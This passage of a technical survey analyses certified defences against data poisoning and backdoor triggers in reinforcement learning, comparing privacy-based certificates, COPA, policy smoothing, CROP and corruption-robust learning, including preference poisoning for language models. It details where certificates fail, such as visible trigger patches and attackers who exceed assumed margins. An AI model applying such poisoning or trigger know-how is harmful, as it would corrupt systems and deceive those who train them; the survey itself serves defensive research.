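The true shares are unknown, and 50 votes leave a lot of uncertainty. In Freeway, which has three actions, even a unanimous vote shows only that the winner's share is at least 85.2% and a rival's at most 14.8%, at the confidence level that Liu and colleagues use. This limits the total ε to 0.875, so with ε = 0.01 per record, a vote by 50 policies can certify at most 87 changes. A unanimous vote by 500 policies would raise the limit to about 206.

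At this limit, poisoning could give the two actions equal shares of about 35.5% each, and a vote by 50 newly trained policies could then go either way. The certificate therefore applies to an ideal vote by an unlimited number of policies, and an actual vote by 50 needs some extra margin. COPA needs no such margin because its certificate applies directly to the 50 policies that vote.

### What the noise costs

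Liu and colleagues tested their method on Freeway and Breakout with the DQN and C51 algorithms. They re-ran COPA's single-step vote with 50 parts for comparison. The table shows the average return in a clean environment and the average number of trajectory changes that an action certificate tolerates.

| Game and training | DQN, clean return | DQN, tolerable trajectories | C51, clean return | C51, tolerable trajectories |
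|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | – | 21.3 | – |
| Freeway, σ = 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| Freeway, σ = 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 15.3 | 37.8 |
| Freeway, σ = 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 15.1 | 49.7 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | – | 389.3 | – |
| Breakout, σ = 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 369.0 | 3.9 |
| Breakout, σ = 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 270.4 | 9.3 |
| Breakout, σ = 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 102.7 | 21.7 |
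| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 330.1 | 6.3 |

In Freeway, most of the loss in return comes with the first level of noise. For DQN, raising σ from 1 to 3 triples the tolerable number of changes and lowers the return by only another 0.9 points. The losses are much larger in Breakout, where at σ = 2 DQN loses 30% of its clean return and C51 loses 74%. The C51 policy with a return of 102.7 also has the largest average certificate in Breakout, so a developer who chose a noise level by the certificate alone would pick the worst-performing policy in the table.

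Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, handles noise better. Its return falls from 96.47 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at σ = 1, 2 and 3, a loss of at most 14%. Liu and colleagues also poisoned the rewards in some of the 2,000 Half Cheetah trajectories and trained with σ = 2:

| Trajectories poisoned | Return with random rewards | Return with reversed rewards | Certified lower bound |
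|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (200) | 79.73 | 68.49 | 48.76 |
| 20% (400) | 75.94 | 60.97 | 23.17 |

The measured returns are far above the certified ones, partly because the bound has to cover every possible attack and partly because these two attacks are simple. They do not change states or actions, while the certificate also covers attackers who rewrite whole trajectories. The lowest return an attacker could cause with 400 false trajectories therefore lies between 23.17 and 60.97, and only stronger attacks or better proofs can narrow that range.

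The certificates depend as much on the choice of privacy accounting as on the noise. All those in the tables use Rényi accounting. With ordinary (ε, δ) accounting, the average certificate for DQN in Freeway at σ = 2 falls from 58.7 trajectories to 0.7, and in Breakout at σ = 1.5 it falls from 7.6 to 0.05. Both of these lower averages are worse than COPA's at a similar return.

### Is it five times better than COPA?

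Liu and colleagues say their certificates are about five times larger than COPA's, comparing the largest number of changes tolerated at any step they evaluated. For DQN, at the noise levels they chose to match COPA's return, this maximum is 66 trajectories in Freeway, compared with COPA's 13, and 99 in Breakout, compared with COPA's 25.

On average, however, the noisy policies' advantage over COPA varies by game. With DQN, it is slightly larger than claimed in Freeway, at 58.7 against 10.1, but very small in Breakout, at 7.6 against 6.6. With C51 in Breakout, the noisy policies average 9.3 against 6.3, but their return is 18% lower than COPA's, so this is not a comparison at matched return.

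Averages close to the maximum, as in Freeway, mean that the policies agree almost all the time. In Breakout, the average is less than a tenth of the maximum, so the high maximum comes from a few steps with near-unanimous votes. Liu and colleagues suggest that these are typically critical moments, when one action is clearly best. Wu and colleagues argue that critical moments instead have small vote margins. Neither group reports the certificates at critical steps separately, so it is unclear from their data who is right. If Wu and colleagues are right, the maximum is a poor guide to safety in Breakout.

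COPA's results also differ between research groups. For the same vote, Wu and colleagues reported averages of 16.78 in Freeway and 2.07 in Breakout, compared with 10.1 and 6.6 in the re-run. The re-run is the fairer comparison because the two groups used different datasets and their agents' returns differed widely. But the gap between their results shows that a ratio between two methods can change a lot with the setup.

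### 7% against 0.008%

For the other headline figure, Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees at least half of the return in Freeway with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. This makes their method look about 900 times better.

The percentages come from datasets of very different sizes. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory. COPA's percentage only makes sense for the dataset that Wu and colleagues used, which is more than a hundred times larger. The same is true in Breakout:

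| Game and method | Trajectories in the dataset | Reported share | Number of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, Liu and colleagues | 976 | 7.17% | about 70 |
| Freeway, COPA | 121,892 | 0.008% | about 10 |
| Breakout, Liu and colleagues | 3,648 | 2.05% | about 75 |
| Breakout, COPA | 209,049 | 0.0075% | about 16 |

Measured in trajectories, the advantage is about sevenfold in Freeway and just under fivefold in Breakout. That is still a real improvement, especially since COPA's figures cover only the opening steps of an episode, while the new certificates cover the whole episode. But COPA's bound holds with certainty for the episode it examines, while the new method bounds an average and relies on statistical estimates.

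A replaced trajectory counts as two changes in COPA but as one in Liu and colleagues' definition. By these definitions, the comparison in Freeway is 70 replaced trajectories for their method against 5 for COPA. But the standard privacy accounting for this kind of training covers adding or removing a record, not replacing one. If Liu and colleagues used it without adjustment, a replacement should count as two changes in their method too, and the advantage would be sevenfold again.

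"Half of the return" may also sound better than it is, because training with noise lowers the return even without an attack. At σ = 3, DQN's clean return in Freeway is 16.0. Half of that is 8.0, or 40% of the 20.1 that DQN achieves without noise. In Breakout at σ = 2, half of the clean return is 35% of the return from training without noise.

Comparing both methods on the same large dataset would be fairer, and noise might then do even better. COPA's limit with 50 parts is 25 changes, whatever the dataset's size. With noise and a fixed batch size, each record enters fewer batches as the dataset grows, so the same privacy budget should cover more false records. Liu and colleagues did not vary the dataset size, and one of their results casts some doubt on this prediction. In Breakout, a given transition is about 550 times less likely to enter a batch than a given trajectory, yet the maximum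 for DQN at σ = 1.5 is 99 for both. Something other than the sampling rate, perhaps the range of privacy parameters in their search, may have set the maximum.

### Seven per cent of what?

The 7.17% applies only to attackers who change whole trajectories. Liu and colleagues report that, for the same guaranteed return, the defence can tolerate about ten times as many changed transitions as changed trajectories. In Freeway, that would be around 700 transitions out of 2 million, or 0.035%. That is only about a third as many transitions as a single Freeway trajectory contains (about 2,000).

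The trajectory certificate is better when the false data is concentrated in a few episodes, since 70 trajectories contain about 143,000 transitions. It is of little use against an attacker who edits one transition in each of several hundred episodes. A developer who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect would want both certificates for the same policy, but each requires its own form of training. Liu and colleagues' goals for future work include noise that adapts during training and a training algorithm that provides both certificates.

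The trajectory budgets are much more useful than COPA's when measured against known attacks. At σ = 2, the Half Cheetah certificate guarantees 56% of the clean return when 10% of the trajectories are false, the same share of the data that Gong and colleagues altered. This guarantee holds only while no trigger is present.

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports that poisoning 1% of a dataset can reduce an agent's performance by 90%. The attack looks for rare patterns of behaviour in the data and poisons them, leaving the agent too few good examples to learn from. In Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset, 1% of the trajectories would be about 10, well within the certified budget, so an attack confined to those 10 could not reduce the average return by 90%. If the poisoning were spread across the whole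 dataset, 1% would be 20,000 transitions, far more than either certificate covers.

### Later work

Research on privacy-based certificates has continued, but mainly outside reinforcement learning. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy directly to backdoors. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses f-divergences, a broad family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ, which is closely related to the measure behind Rényi privacy. The large gap between ordinary and Rényi accounting suggests that better accounting of this kind could strengthen certificates for policies without changing how they are trained. Nobody appears to have published a direct successor to Liu and colleagues' method for offline reinforcement learning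 yet.

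## What a poisoning certificate says once a trigger appears

A policy with a well-hidden backdoor can have an excellent reward certificate. In COPA, Wu and colleagues aim to certify a policy's performance in a clean environment, and Liu and colleagues also bound returns in a clean environment. A backdoored policy performs well there by definition, so a guaranteed return without the trigger does not limit what the policy might do when the trigger appears.

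The two groups' definitions still imply some protection against triggers. The next three arguments are inferences from those definitions, not results that either group claims.

### The action at a triggered observation

The proof of COPA's action certificate depends only on vote counts, so the certificate holds at any observation, including a triggered one. Suppose a trigger f changes the observation s to s + f, and 50 policies vote 40 to 10 for braking there. If ties go to braking, the tolerable poisoning size is 15. So if the attacker changed at most 15 trajectories, policies trained on clean data would also have voted to brake at s + f.

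This rules out a planted response, but it does not show that braking is right for the true state. If the trigger hides a pedestrian from the camera, every policy trained on clean data may drive on, and a unanimous vote for driving on gets the largest possible certificate. The certified action matches what clean data would have produced at s only if the trigger does not affect policies trained on clean data. Many backdoors should meet this condition, since Kiourti and colleagues make it part of their definition. Such a backdoor cannot change a certified action unless the attacker exceeds the budget.

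An attacker who far exceeds the poisoning limit can get the largest certificate, as can an attacker who uses a compromised software library. Altering 10% of COPA's Freeway dataset, the share Gong and colleagues used, would put about 240 false trajectories in each of the 50 policies' training data, perhaps enough for all of them to learn the backdoor.

### Clean data or the data at hand

Both groups' definitions start from a clean dataset and consider every poisoned version of it within the budget. A developer has only one dataset, which may be poisoned, and doesn't know what the clean one looked like. Certificates for actions still work in this case, because undoing an attack takes as many changes as making it. A developer who is confident that the attacker changed at most 10 trajectories can therefore assume that any action with a tolerable size of 10 or more is the same action that training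 on the clean data would have produced. A person can check the other actions.

A guarantee about other attacks on the clean data needs twice the margin. The dataset at hand may differ from the clean one by 10 changes, and another poisoned version may differ from the clean one by 10 different changes, so the two poisoned versions may be 20 changes apart. To show that no attack with 10 changes could have altered the action, the developer therefore needs a tolerable size of 20 with the data at hand.

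Reward certificates are less useful when they are computed from poisoned data. COPA's lower bound then also applies to the policy that clean data would have produced, but the developer doesn't have that policy. An upper bound on the clean policy's return would show how much the poisoning may have lowered the return. COPA's tree search could provide this bound by recording the highest return on any path instead of the lowest.

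The privacy inequality also gives an upper bound on how much the poisoning lowered the score. Suppose the policies trained on the poisoned data average 12 points out of a possible 20, and the attacker made about 70 changes, for a total ε of ln 2 and a total δ of 0.001. The policies fall 8 points short of the maximum. Poisoning can at most double the shortfall and add 0.02, so the clean shortfall was at least (8 − 0.02)/2 = 3.99. Clean data would therefore have given an average of at most 16.01 points, so the poisoning lowered the average by at most about 4.

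### The return under a fixed trigger

The privacy bound of Liu and colleagues also holds for episodes with a trigger, since playing them still makes no use of the training data. For any fixed rule that decides when and how the trigger appears,

J_poisoned(f) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J_clean(f) − bδ)

where b is the largest possible return, and both averages are returns with the trigger active. The rule may react to the agent's behaviour, or even depend on the policy's weights, as long as it is the same for both sets of policies.

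J_clean(f) is the return that policies trained on clean data get when they face the trigger. The developer can't measure this return without knowing the trigger, and even then would need clean data to train those policies.

If the trigger has no effect on policies trained on clean data, J_clean(f) equals J_clean, which the developer can bound from ordinary tests. Suppose the policies at hand average 16 points out of 20 without a trigger, with the same ε and δ as before. By the shortfall bound, policies trained on clean data would average at least 11.98 points, with or without the trigger. By the privacy inequality again, the policies at hand average at least (11.98 − 0.02)/2 = 5.98 points when the trigger is active.

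A developer can get a guarantee against backdoors from a privacy certificate, but the guarantee is weak and depends on an untestable assumption about the trigger. Like the original certificate, it is also an average over training runs.

### Adding noise to the observations

*Randomized smoothing* is a certification method that needs no assumption about the training data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed a widely used version for image classifiers. The user classifies many copies of an input, each with Gaussian noise added, and takes the most common answer. If a trigger is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the triggered input overlap heavily with those of the clean input, so the answers can't differ much.

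This argument doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it also holds for a backdoored policy. A backdoor that reliably responds to noisy copies of a triggered observation must also respond to some noisy copies of the clean one. The user would then notice the damage when testing the policy on clean observations with added noise. The argument doesn't depend on the trigger's direction either, so smoothing also covers small enough triggers in the safe subspace, where the projection of Bharti and colleagues doesn't remove them.

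To extend this to whole episodes, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent add fresh noise with standard deviation σ to every new observation. They limit the attacker's perturbations f₁, f₂, … by their combined length over the episode:

√(‖f₁‖² + ‖f₂‖² + …) ≤ B

The attacker can spend this budget evenly or save it for critical moments. If an outcome, such as winning the game, has probability of at least p with noise but no attack, then under any such attack its probability is at least

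Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For an agent that wins 99% of noisy clean games, the guaranteed win rate is 90.8% at B = σ, 62.8% at B = 2σ and 25% at B = 3σ.

This formula was known for single inputs, but the single-input proof fails in a game. The attacker can learn something about the noise the agent has drawn from the agent's actions, and choose later perturbations accordingly. The observations under attack are then no longer the clean ones plus a fixed shift and Gaussian noise.

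Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting doesn't help the attacker in the worst case. They show that for any randomized attacker, some deterministic attacker does at least as much damage. They then merge the last two perturbations into a single earlier one with the same combined length. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the length matters, and the merged attack has the same worst-case effect. Repeating this moves the attacker's whole budget into one coordinate of the first observation, where the formula for a single input applies.

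The bound is also tight. An attacker can reach it exactly in a one-step game where the policy picks the losing action when the first noisy number exceeds a threshold. A tighter bound would need assumptions about the game or the policy.

The user bounds an average return by playing many noisy clean episodes, applying the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible return, and adding up the results. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead finds a lower bound on the average return directly by optimisation.

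Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per task and a 95% confidence level. In the pole-balancing task Cartpole and a one-goal version of Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed return against any attack was higher than the undefended agents' actual return under one practical attack. The smoothed agents did much better against an adapted attack than their certificate guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

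For a full game of Pong, played until one side has 21 goals, the method gave no useful certificate. To spoil every round, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same. The theorem must also hold for games in which one early perturbation ruins every later round, although the rounds in Pong are nearly independent.

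### Certifying one action at a time

Several of COPA's authors had earlier developed a smoothing method for single actions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average a network's estimates of each action's long-run value over many noisy copies of the observation, then take the action with the highest average. No perturbation shorter than

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change that action. Here q₁ and q₂ are the average values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1.

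The best two actions often have similar values, because the agent can correct a poor choice at the next step. On a scale from 0 to 100, values of 60 and 55 give an r of only 0.064σ, compared with 2.33σ for values of 99 and 1, as at the fork in Bharti and colleagues' example.

More noise increases σ but also blurs the difference between the actions. Freeway policies kept playing well with a lot of noise, and Wu and colleagues tested them with σ up to 1.0. In Pong, they found values from 0.01 to 0.03 suitable for almost all the training methods they compared. The certified size in Pong also rose and fell periodically during play. In Freeway, more noise barely improved the certificates of policies trained in the ordinary way, with random noise, or on adversarial perturbations. The certificates improved steadily only for two versions of Zhang and colleagues' training method and for RadialRL,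 which trains against a worst-case loss. A user who downloads a policy can add noise without retraining, but cannot control how well the policy tolerates it.

CROP also provides two kinds of bound on the return. One comes from a tree search that considers increasingly large perturbations. COPA's search was based on this one but increases the number of changed trajectories instead. Both searches have the same problem with long episodes, and in Pong CROP's gave non-zero bounds only for small noise and small attacks.

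The other kind adds noise throughout the episode and bounds either the average return or a percentile of it, such as the median. Wu and colleagues consider the bound on the average too loose for practical use. They warn that their proof doesn't cover attackers who adapt during the episode, but the percentile bound uses the same formula as Kumar and colleagues' theorem, which does cover such attackers.

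### The certified sizes and a visible patch

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3-by-3 patch that turns black pixels white has a length of √9 = 3. The table compares this and other triggers with the largest perturbations that smoothing could certify, calculated from the formulas above for 10,000 noisy samples and 95% confidence. The samples are copies of one observation when certifying an action, and clean episodes when certifying a return.

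| Trigger or certificate | Length |
|---|---|
| 3-by-3 patch in one frame | 3 |
| 6-by-6 square in one frame | 6 |
| 3-by-3 patch in all 100 frames of a short episode | 30 |
| Certificate for one action, σ = 0.03 | at most 0.07 |
| Certificate for one action, σ = 1 | at most 2.25 |
| Certificate for the median return, whole episode, σ = 0.03 | at most 0.10 |
| Certificate for the median return, whole episode, σ = 1 | at most 3.4 |

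The figures for one action require the best action to have the highest possible value and the runner-up the lowest, so real certificates will usually be much smaller. The guarantee for the median return is also very weak at its limit, where it ensures only that the median under attack is no lower than the worst of the 10,000 noisy clean episodes.

At σ = 0.03, the largest noise in the suitable range for Pong, smoothing can certify an action against a patch that changes nine pixels by about five grey levels out of 255. A patch that turns those pixels from black to white is more than 40 times too large to certify. Even at σ = 1, where the noise is as large as the whole range of pixel values, the certificate for one action does not cover a black-to-white 3-by-3 patch in a single frame.

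The sizes are small because only the noise's component along the trigger helps to hide the trigger. With σ = 0.03 on all 7,056 pixels of a frame, that component is typically about 0.03. The noise has a total length of about 2.5, nearly that of the patch, but it is spread over as many directions as there are pixels.

The guarantee from smoothing therefore covers faint triggers but not the visible patches used in most of the attacks described so far. It also does not cover triggers that are real events, such as an opponent standing still, because these do not falsify the observation.

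### Limiting the data and the trigger together

Some certificates for image classifiers are designed specifically for backdoors. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) add Gaussian noise to the training images, train many classifiers on differently noised copies and combine their predictions by voting. The certificate holds only if the combined size of the patterns that the attacker adds to the training images stays below a bound. It guarantees that a test image gets the same prediction after poisoned training as after clean training. It therefore has the same weakness as COPA's certificate at a triggered observation, because the clean classifier may also misclassify the image.

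In *BagFlip* (2022), Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni certify predictions against limited changes to both the training data and the test input. They train many classifiers, each on a random sample of the data with some features and labels randomly changed. They also randomly change the test input, so the certificate covers an attacker who poisons some training examples and then adds a trigger that alters a limited number of features.

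*PECAN* (2023), by the same three researchers, uses no such randomness. It trains networks on separate parts of the data, as COPA does with policies. It then uses an existing verification method to check whether any trigger within the limit could change each network's answer at the given input. Only networks that pass count as reliable votes.

No equivalent of PECAN for reinforcement-learning policies appears to have been published by 2026, but combining COPA's vote with CROP's certificates should extend its idea to a single action. Suppose 50 smoothed policies vote 31, 12 and 7 for three actions at a triggered observation. COPA's certificate holds for up to 9 changed trajectories, but it only compares policies at that same observation.

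Suppose CROP can certify 27 of the 31 leading votes against every trigger shorter than r. In the worst case, the other 23 policies all vote for the same rival at the true observation. The leader would still win by 27 to 23, and if ties go in its favour, it could lose two more votes to the rival and still win. So if the attacker changed at most two trajectories and the trigger is shorter than r, the agent takes the action that policies trained on clean data would have taken at the true observation. If this held at every step in a deterministic environment, the trigger would have no effect on the episode.

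This certificate would need no assumption about how clean policies respond to the trigger. But it would tolerate 2 changes instead of 9, and r would still be far too small to cover a visible patch in a game like Pong. With 10,000 noisy copies per policy, each action would also take 500,000 network evaluations. Each of the 50 policies would have to tolerate noise after learning from only a fiftieth of the data. Their smoothing certificates would all have to hold at once, so each would need a stricter confidence level.

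## Learning near-optimal policies from corrupted rewards and transitions

The poisoning certificates described so far use a policy trained on clean data as the standard, but that policy may itself be poor. Another line of theory compares the learned policy with the optimal one. It measures the *shortfall*, which is the optimal policy's expected return minus the learned policy's, both in the true environment. Its theorems apply to a learning algorithm on every problem of a given kind, whereas a certificate based on a vote count applies to one set of trained policies.

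### An attacker who changes as little as possible

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who knows the environment and alters only the rewards to make the agent adopt a target policy. The attacker makes the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that puts the target policy ahead of every other deterministic policy by at least a margin m. The size of the change has no fixed limit, but the defence can infer something about the original rewards because the attacker never changes them more than necessary.

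Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions with true rewards of 10 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. The attacker wants the agent to choose C, and requires C's reward to appear at least 1 higher than any other. The smallest change that achieves this lowers A's reward by 4 and raises C's by 4, so the agent sees rewards of 6, 2 and 7.

A defender who knows the margin can infer which true rewards are possible. A trails C by exactly 1, so the attacker may have changed both. B trails by 5, so the attacker had no reason to change it. The true rewards for A, B and C must therefore be 6 + x, 2 and 7 − x, for some x of at least 0. If the agent chooses C more often than A, a large x can make its average reward arbitrarily low. If it chooses A at least as often as C, the worst case is x = 0. The best policy under that restriction chooses A and C half the time each and earns 6.5, whatever x is.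 An undefended agent earns 3. Always choosing A would earn 10 here but guarantees only 6, because the observed rewards might be the true ones.

For tasks with many states, the defender solves a linear program over how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true return is at least its return under the altered rewards, a lower bound the agent can compute.

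In the example, the defence halves the shortfall, from 7 to 3.5. When actions do not affect which states come next, it always removes about half, apart from a term that grows with the margin and the number of states. No defence can guarantee a better factor on every such problem. When actions do affect later states, the defended agent can do worse than the undefended one by any amount, although the guarantee on its return still holds.

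### Misjudging the margin

In practice, the defender has to guess an upper limit for m. If the guess is too low, the defence has no effect. In the example, a defender who assumes a margin of at most 0.5 takes C's lead as genuine and earns 3. If the guess is high enough and the attacker has altered the rewards, the defence works as well as if m were known, because the defender can work out m from the smallest gap in the altered rewards. A high guess reduces the agent's earnings only when the rewards are unaltered. If 6, 2 and 7 are the true values, the cautious agent earns 6.5 instead of 7.

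An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it. If the limit is 2, the attacker can create a margin of 3 by changing A to 5 and C to 8, which increases the size of the change only from 5.7 to 7.1.

A wasteful attacker is even more dangerous. Suppose the attacker reports 0 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C. The defender splits its choices between B and C and computes a guarantee of 6.5, but it earns 2.5, which is less than the undefended agent earns. Banihashem and colleagues leave attacks with a different structure to future work. Random noise in the altered rewards also weakens the defence, because it can no longer identify every action exactly at the margin. In their tests the defence still did better than no defence, but anyone who estimates rewards from samples will face this problem.

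Some environments resist reward poisoning without a defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that model rewards as a weighted sum of known features. If such a learner chooses among a low, a medium and a high dose, and the medium dose's features are the average of the other two, its modelled reward is also their average, so no alteration can make it strictly the best. The paper gives an optimisation problem that detects such obstacles for any target policy. If an obstacle exists, forcing the policy on a standard learner requires a total alteration that grows in proportion to the length of training. If none exists, the alteration needed per episode shrinks towards zero. The test applies to the linear model and may not hold for the nonlinear environment that the model approximates.

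### False transitions in recorded data

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021; a different group from the one that bounded the effect of perturbed observations) let the attacker falsify next states as well as rewards. The attacker inspects N recorded transitions and can replace a fraction ε of them with arbitrary data. Each episode lasts H steps, and the average reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. In the simplest case, a table, each state-action pair has its own feature, so d is the number of pairs.

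Their algorithm, *robust least-squares value iteration*, works backwards through the episode:

1. Split the data at random into H parts, one for each step, and begin with the last step.
2. Add each record's reward to the estimated value of its next state, which is zero after the last step.
3. Fit these sums to the features with a robust regression method, which limits the influence of a small share of false points.
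4. If the data leave parts of the environment thinly covered, subtract a penalty from the estimates there.
5. Choose the action with the highest estimate in each state, then move to the preceding step.

The guarantee depends on *coverage*, which describes how much of the environment the clean data include. Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. In a table, this is the rarest pair's share of the data, and it can never exceed 1/d. If ξ is positive, the algorithm needs no penalty, and with high probability

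shortfall ≤ c₁ · [(σ + H) · H^(3/2) · poly(d)/(ξ√N) + (σ + H) · H² · ε/ξ]

where σ measures the noise in the rewards, poly(d) is some polynomial in d, and c₁ depends on the chosen failure probability. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With the best possible coverage and little noise, the second term is about H³dε.

No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below the order of Hdε. For example, with 100 pairs, 100,000 transitions and ε = 0.1%, the attacker can falsify 100 records. The rarest pair has at most 1,000 records, so changing 100 of its rewards from 0 to 1 raises its average by at least 0.1. Suppose another action's true reward lies halfway between the rare pair's original and altered averages. The learner cannot tell whether the higher average is genuine, and a wrong guess in either direction loses 0.05 per step, or 2.5 points out of a possible 50 over 50 steps.

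A larger d helps the attacker because the records are spread over more pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the same 100 false records could replace all the learner's data on the rarest one. Robust methods for ordinary prediction avoid this dependence on dimension because their error is averaged over all the data, and the attacker cannot pick one small part to ruin.

The upper bound is far above this unavoidable loss. With c₁ = 1 and no noise, H³dε is 12,500 in the example with 100 pairs, while no policy can earn more than 50. The bound becomes informative only when ε is below 0.0004%, which is less than half a record out of 100,000.

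### Offline and online learning

Recorded data rarely cover every state-action pair, so Zhang and colleagues also prove a guarantee under a weaker condition, which compares the data with any chosen good policy. In the tabular case, the *relative condition number* κ is the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a pair and how often the pair occurs in the data. The part of the bound due to corruption grows with H²d√(κε), so a hundredfold reduction in false records lowers it only tenfold. The algorithm also needs ε, or a close upper bound on it, to set its penalty.

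Zhang and colleagues prove that this last requirement is unavoidable. Suppose 1% of the records are of action 1, with an average reward of 1, and the rest are of action 2, with an average reward of 0.5. If the data are clean, action 1 is better. But an attacker with ε = 1% could have produced the same records in an environment where action 1 always earns 0. A learner that finds the best action whenever the data are clean must choose action 1, so it loses 0.5 in the second environment, however many records it has.

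An *online* learner, which interacts with the environment during training, could try action 1 more often and find out. Some online algorithms therefore tolerate corruption without knowing its level. In 2021 online learning also seemed to avoid the dependence on dimension, because the best known lower bound for the online setting was of order Hε.

Work on *bandits*, which are one-step decision problems, has since weakened that contrast. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) reports that early guarantees multiplied the total corruption ζ by the number of rounds T, while later ones added it, giving a total shortfall of order d√T + dζ for linear problems. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) reaches the same rate when the rewards are adversarial and the attacker corrupts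 each observed reward after seeing the learner's action. Such an attacker can wait for rounds in which the learner takes a rarely tried action, where each unit of corruption does the most damage. No algorithm can improve on the term dζ, so online learners face the same factor d against this attacker. For multi-step problems, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) describes earlier results with a shortfall over K episodes of order √K plus the total corruption, and a matching lower bound.

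### Beyond linear models

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the offline theory to general function classes, which can include neural networks. It measures corruption by ζ, the total amount by which the attacker shifts the expected reward plus the value of the next state, rather than by the number of false records.

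A false record does the most damage where the data contain few similar ones, so their algorithm gives such records less weight in the regression. The right weights depend on how uncertain the fitted functions are, which itself depends on the weights, so the algorithm recalculates both until they settle. With n episodes and a total return between 0 and 1, the shortfall is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

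H · √(ln M/(C · n)) + ζ/(C · n)

where M measures the richness of the function class and C measures coverage. In linear models with good coverage, the second term is dζ/n, which nearly matches the lower bound. Corruption of up to about √n therefore leaves the bound at the same order as for clean data. The theorem requires the learner to know ζ.

In their experiments, Ye and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among ten networks and treated the corruption level as a setting to tune, so the theorem does not strictly cover these tests. Across three simulated robots and four kinds of corruption, the average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method without weights. Adversarially corrupted rewards still cut the Half Cheetah robot's return to 1,017, compared with 7,300 under randomly corrupted rewards.

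*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) reports that even robust algorithms fail when observations are corrupted or several kinds of corruption occur together. It improves the results by changing the optimiser but gives no guarantee. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) is a theoretical study of sparse problems, in which only a few features matter.

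### Corrupted preferences

A learner can also infer rewards from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. In the standard model, the probability that someone prefers the first trajectory is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is its total reward minus the second's. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets an attacker change a fraction ε of the comparisons, including the trajectories themselves.

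Their method fits a reward model by alternating between choosing the 1 − ε fraction of comparisons that the model explains best and refitting the model to them. With partial coverage, it then uses a robust offline algorithm to plan for the least favourable rewards consistent with the data.

The bounds that Mandal and colleagues prove depend heavily on coverage. If one comparison in 10,000 is false (ε = 0.0001), the factor that comes from ε is about 0.002 with full coverage. It is 0.1 when only the relative condition number is limited, because the bound then grows with ε^(1/4), and 0.01 under a different coverage condition, where the bound grows with √ε. Powers of H and d multiply all of these factors.

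*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) instead adds an unknown offset to g for each comparison and assumes that most offsets are zero. This handles wrong answers but not altered trajectories. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also studies false labels, for language models.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several agents. It bounds the *Nash gap*, the amount an agent could gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. The bound is of order √ε if the data cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent.

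### What a small shortfall permits at a trigger

Nobody appears to have applied these bounds to triggers, so this argument is an inference. Suppose a theorem guarantees an average return within 1 point of an optimum of 100. The learned policy might lose 1 point in every episode, or lose all 100 points in one episode out of 100. Both policies average 99 in ordinary use. But if a trigger causes the total failures, an attacker can cause one in every episode. If the trigger never occurs naturally, the backdoor does not lower the average return in ordinary use at all.

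In the linear setting of Zhang and colleagues, full coverage limits the error of the estimated values at every state and action, including those that never occur in the data. Suppose the trigger is a traffic signal with red and green lit together, and each action's value is a constant plus one weight for red and one for green. Observations of red alone, green alone and neither lit determine all three numbers, and therefore the value when both are lit. To change the response to the trigger, an attacker must also distort the values for ordinary signals, and the theorem limits that distortion. The projection of Bharti and colleagues does not remove this trigger, but the linear model cannot represent a separate response to it.

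The two guarantees rest on nearly opposite assumptions. The projection defends against triggers in directions that clean observations barely occupy, while full coverage means that the learner's features have no such directions.

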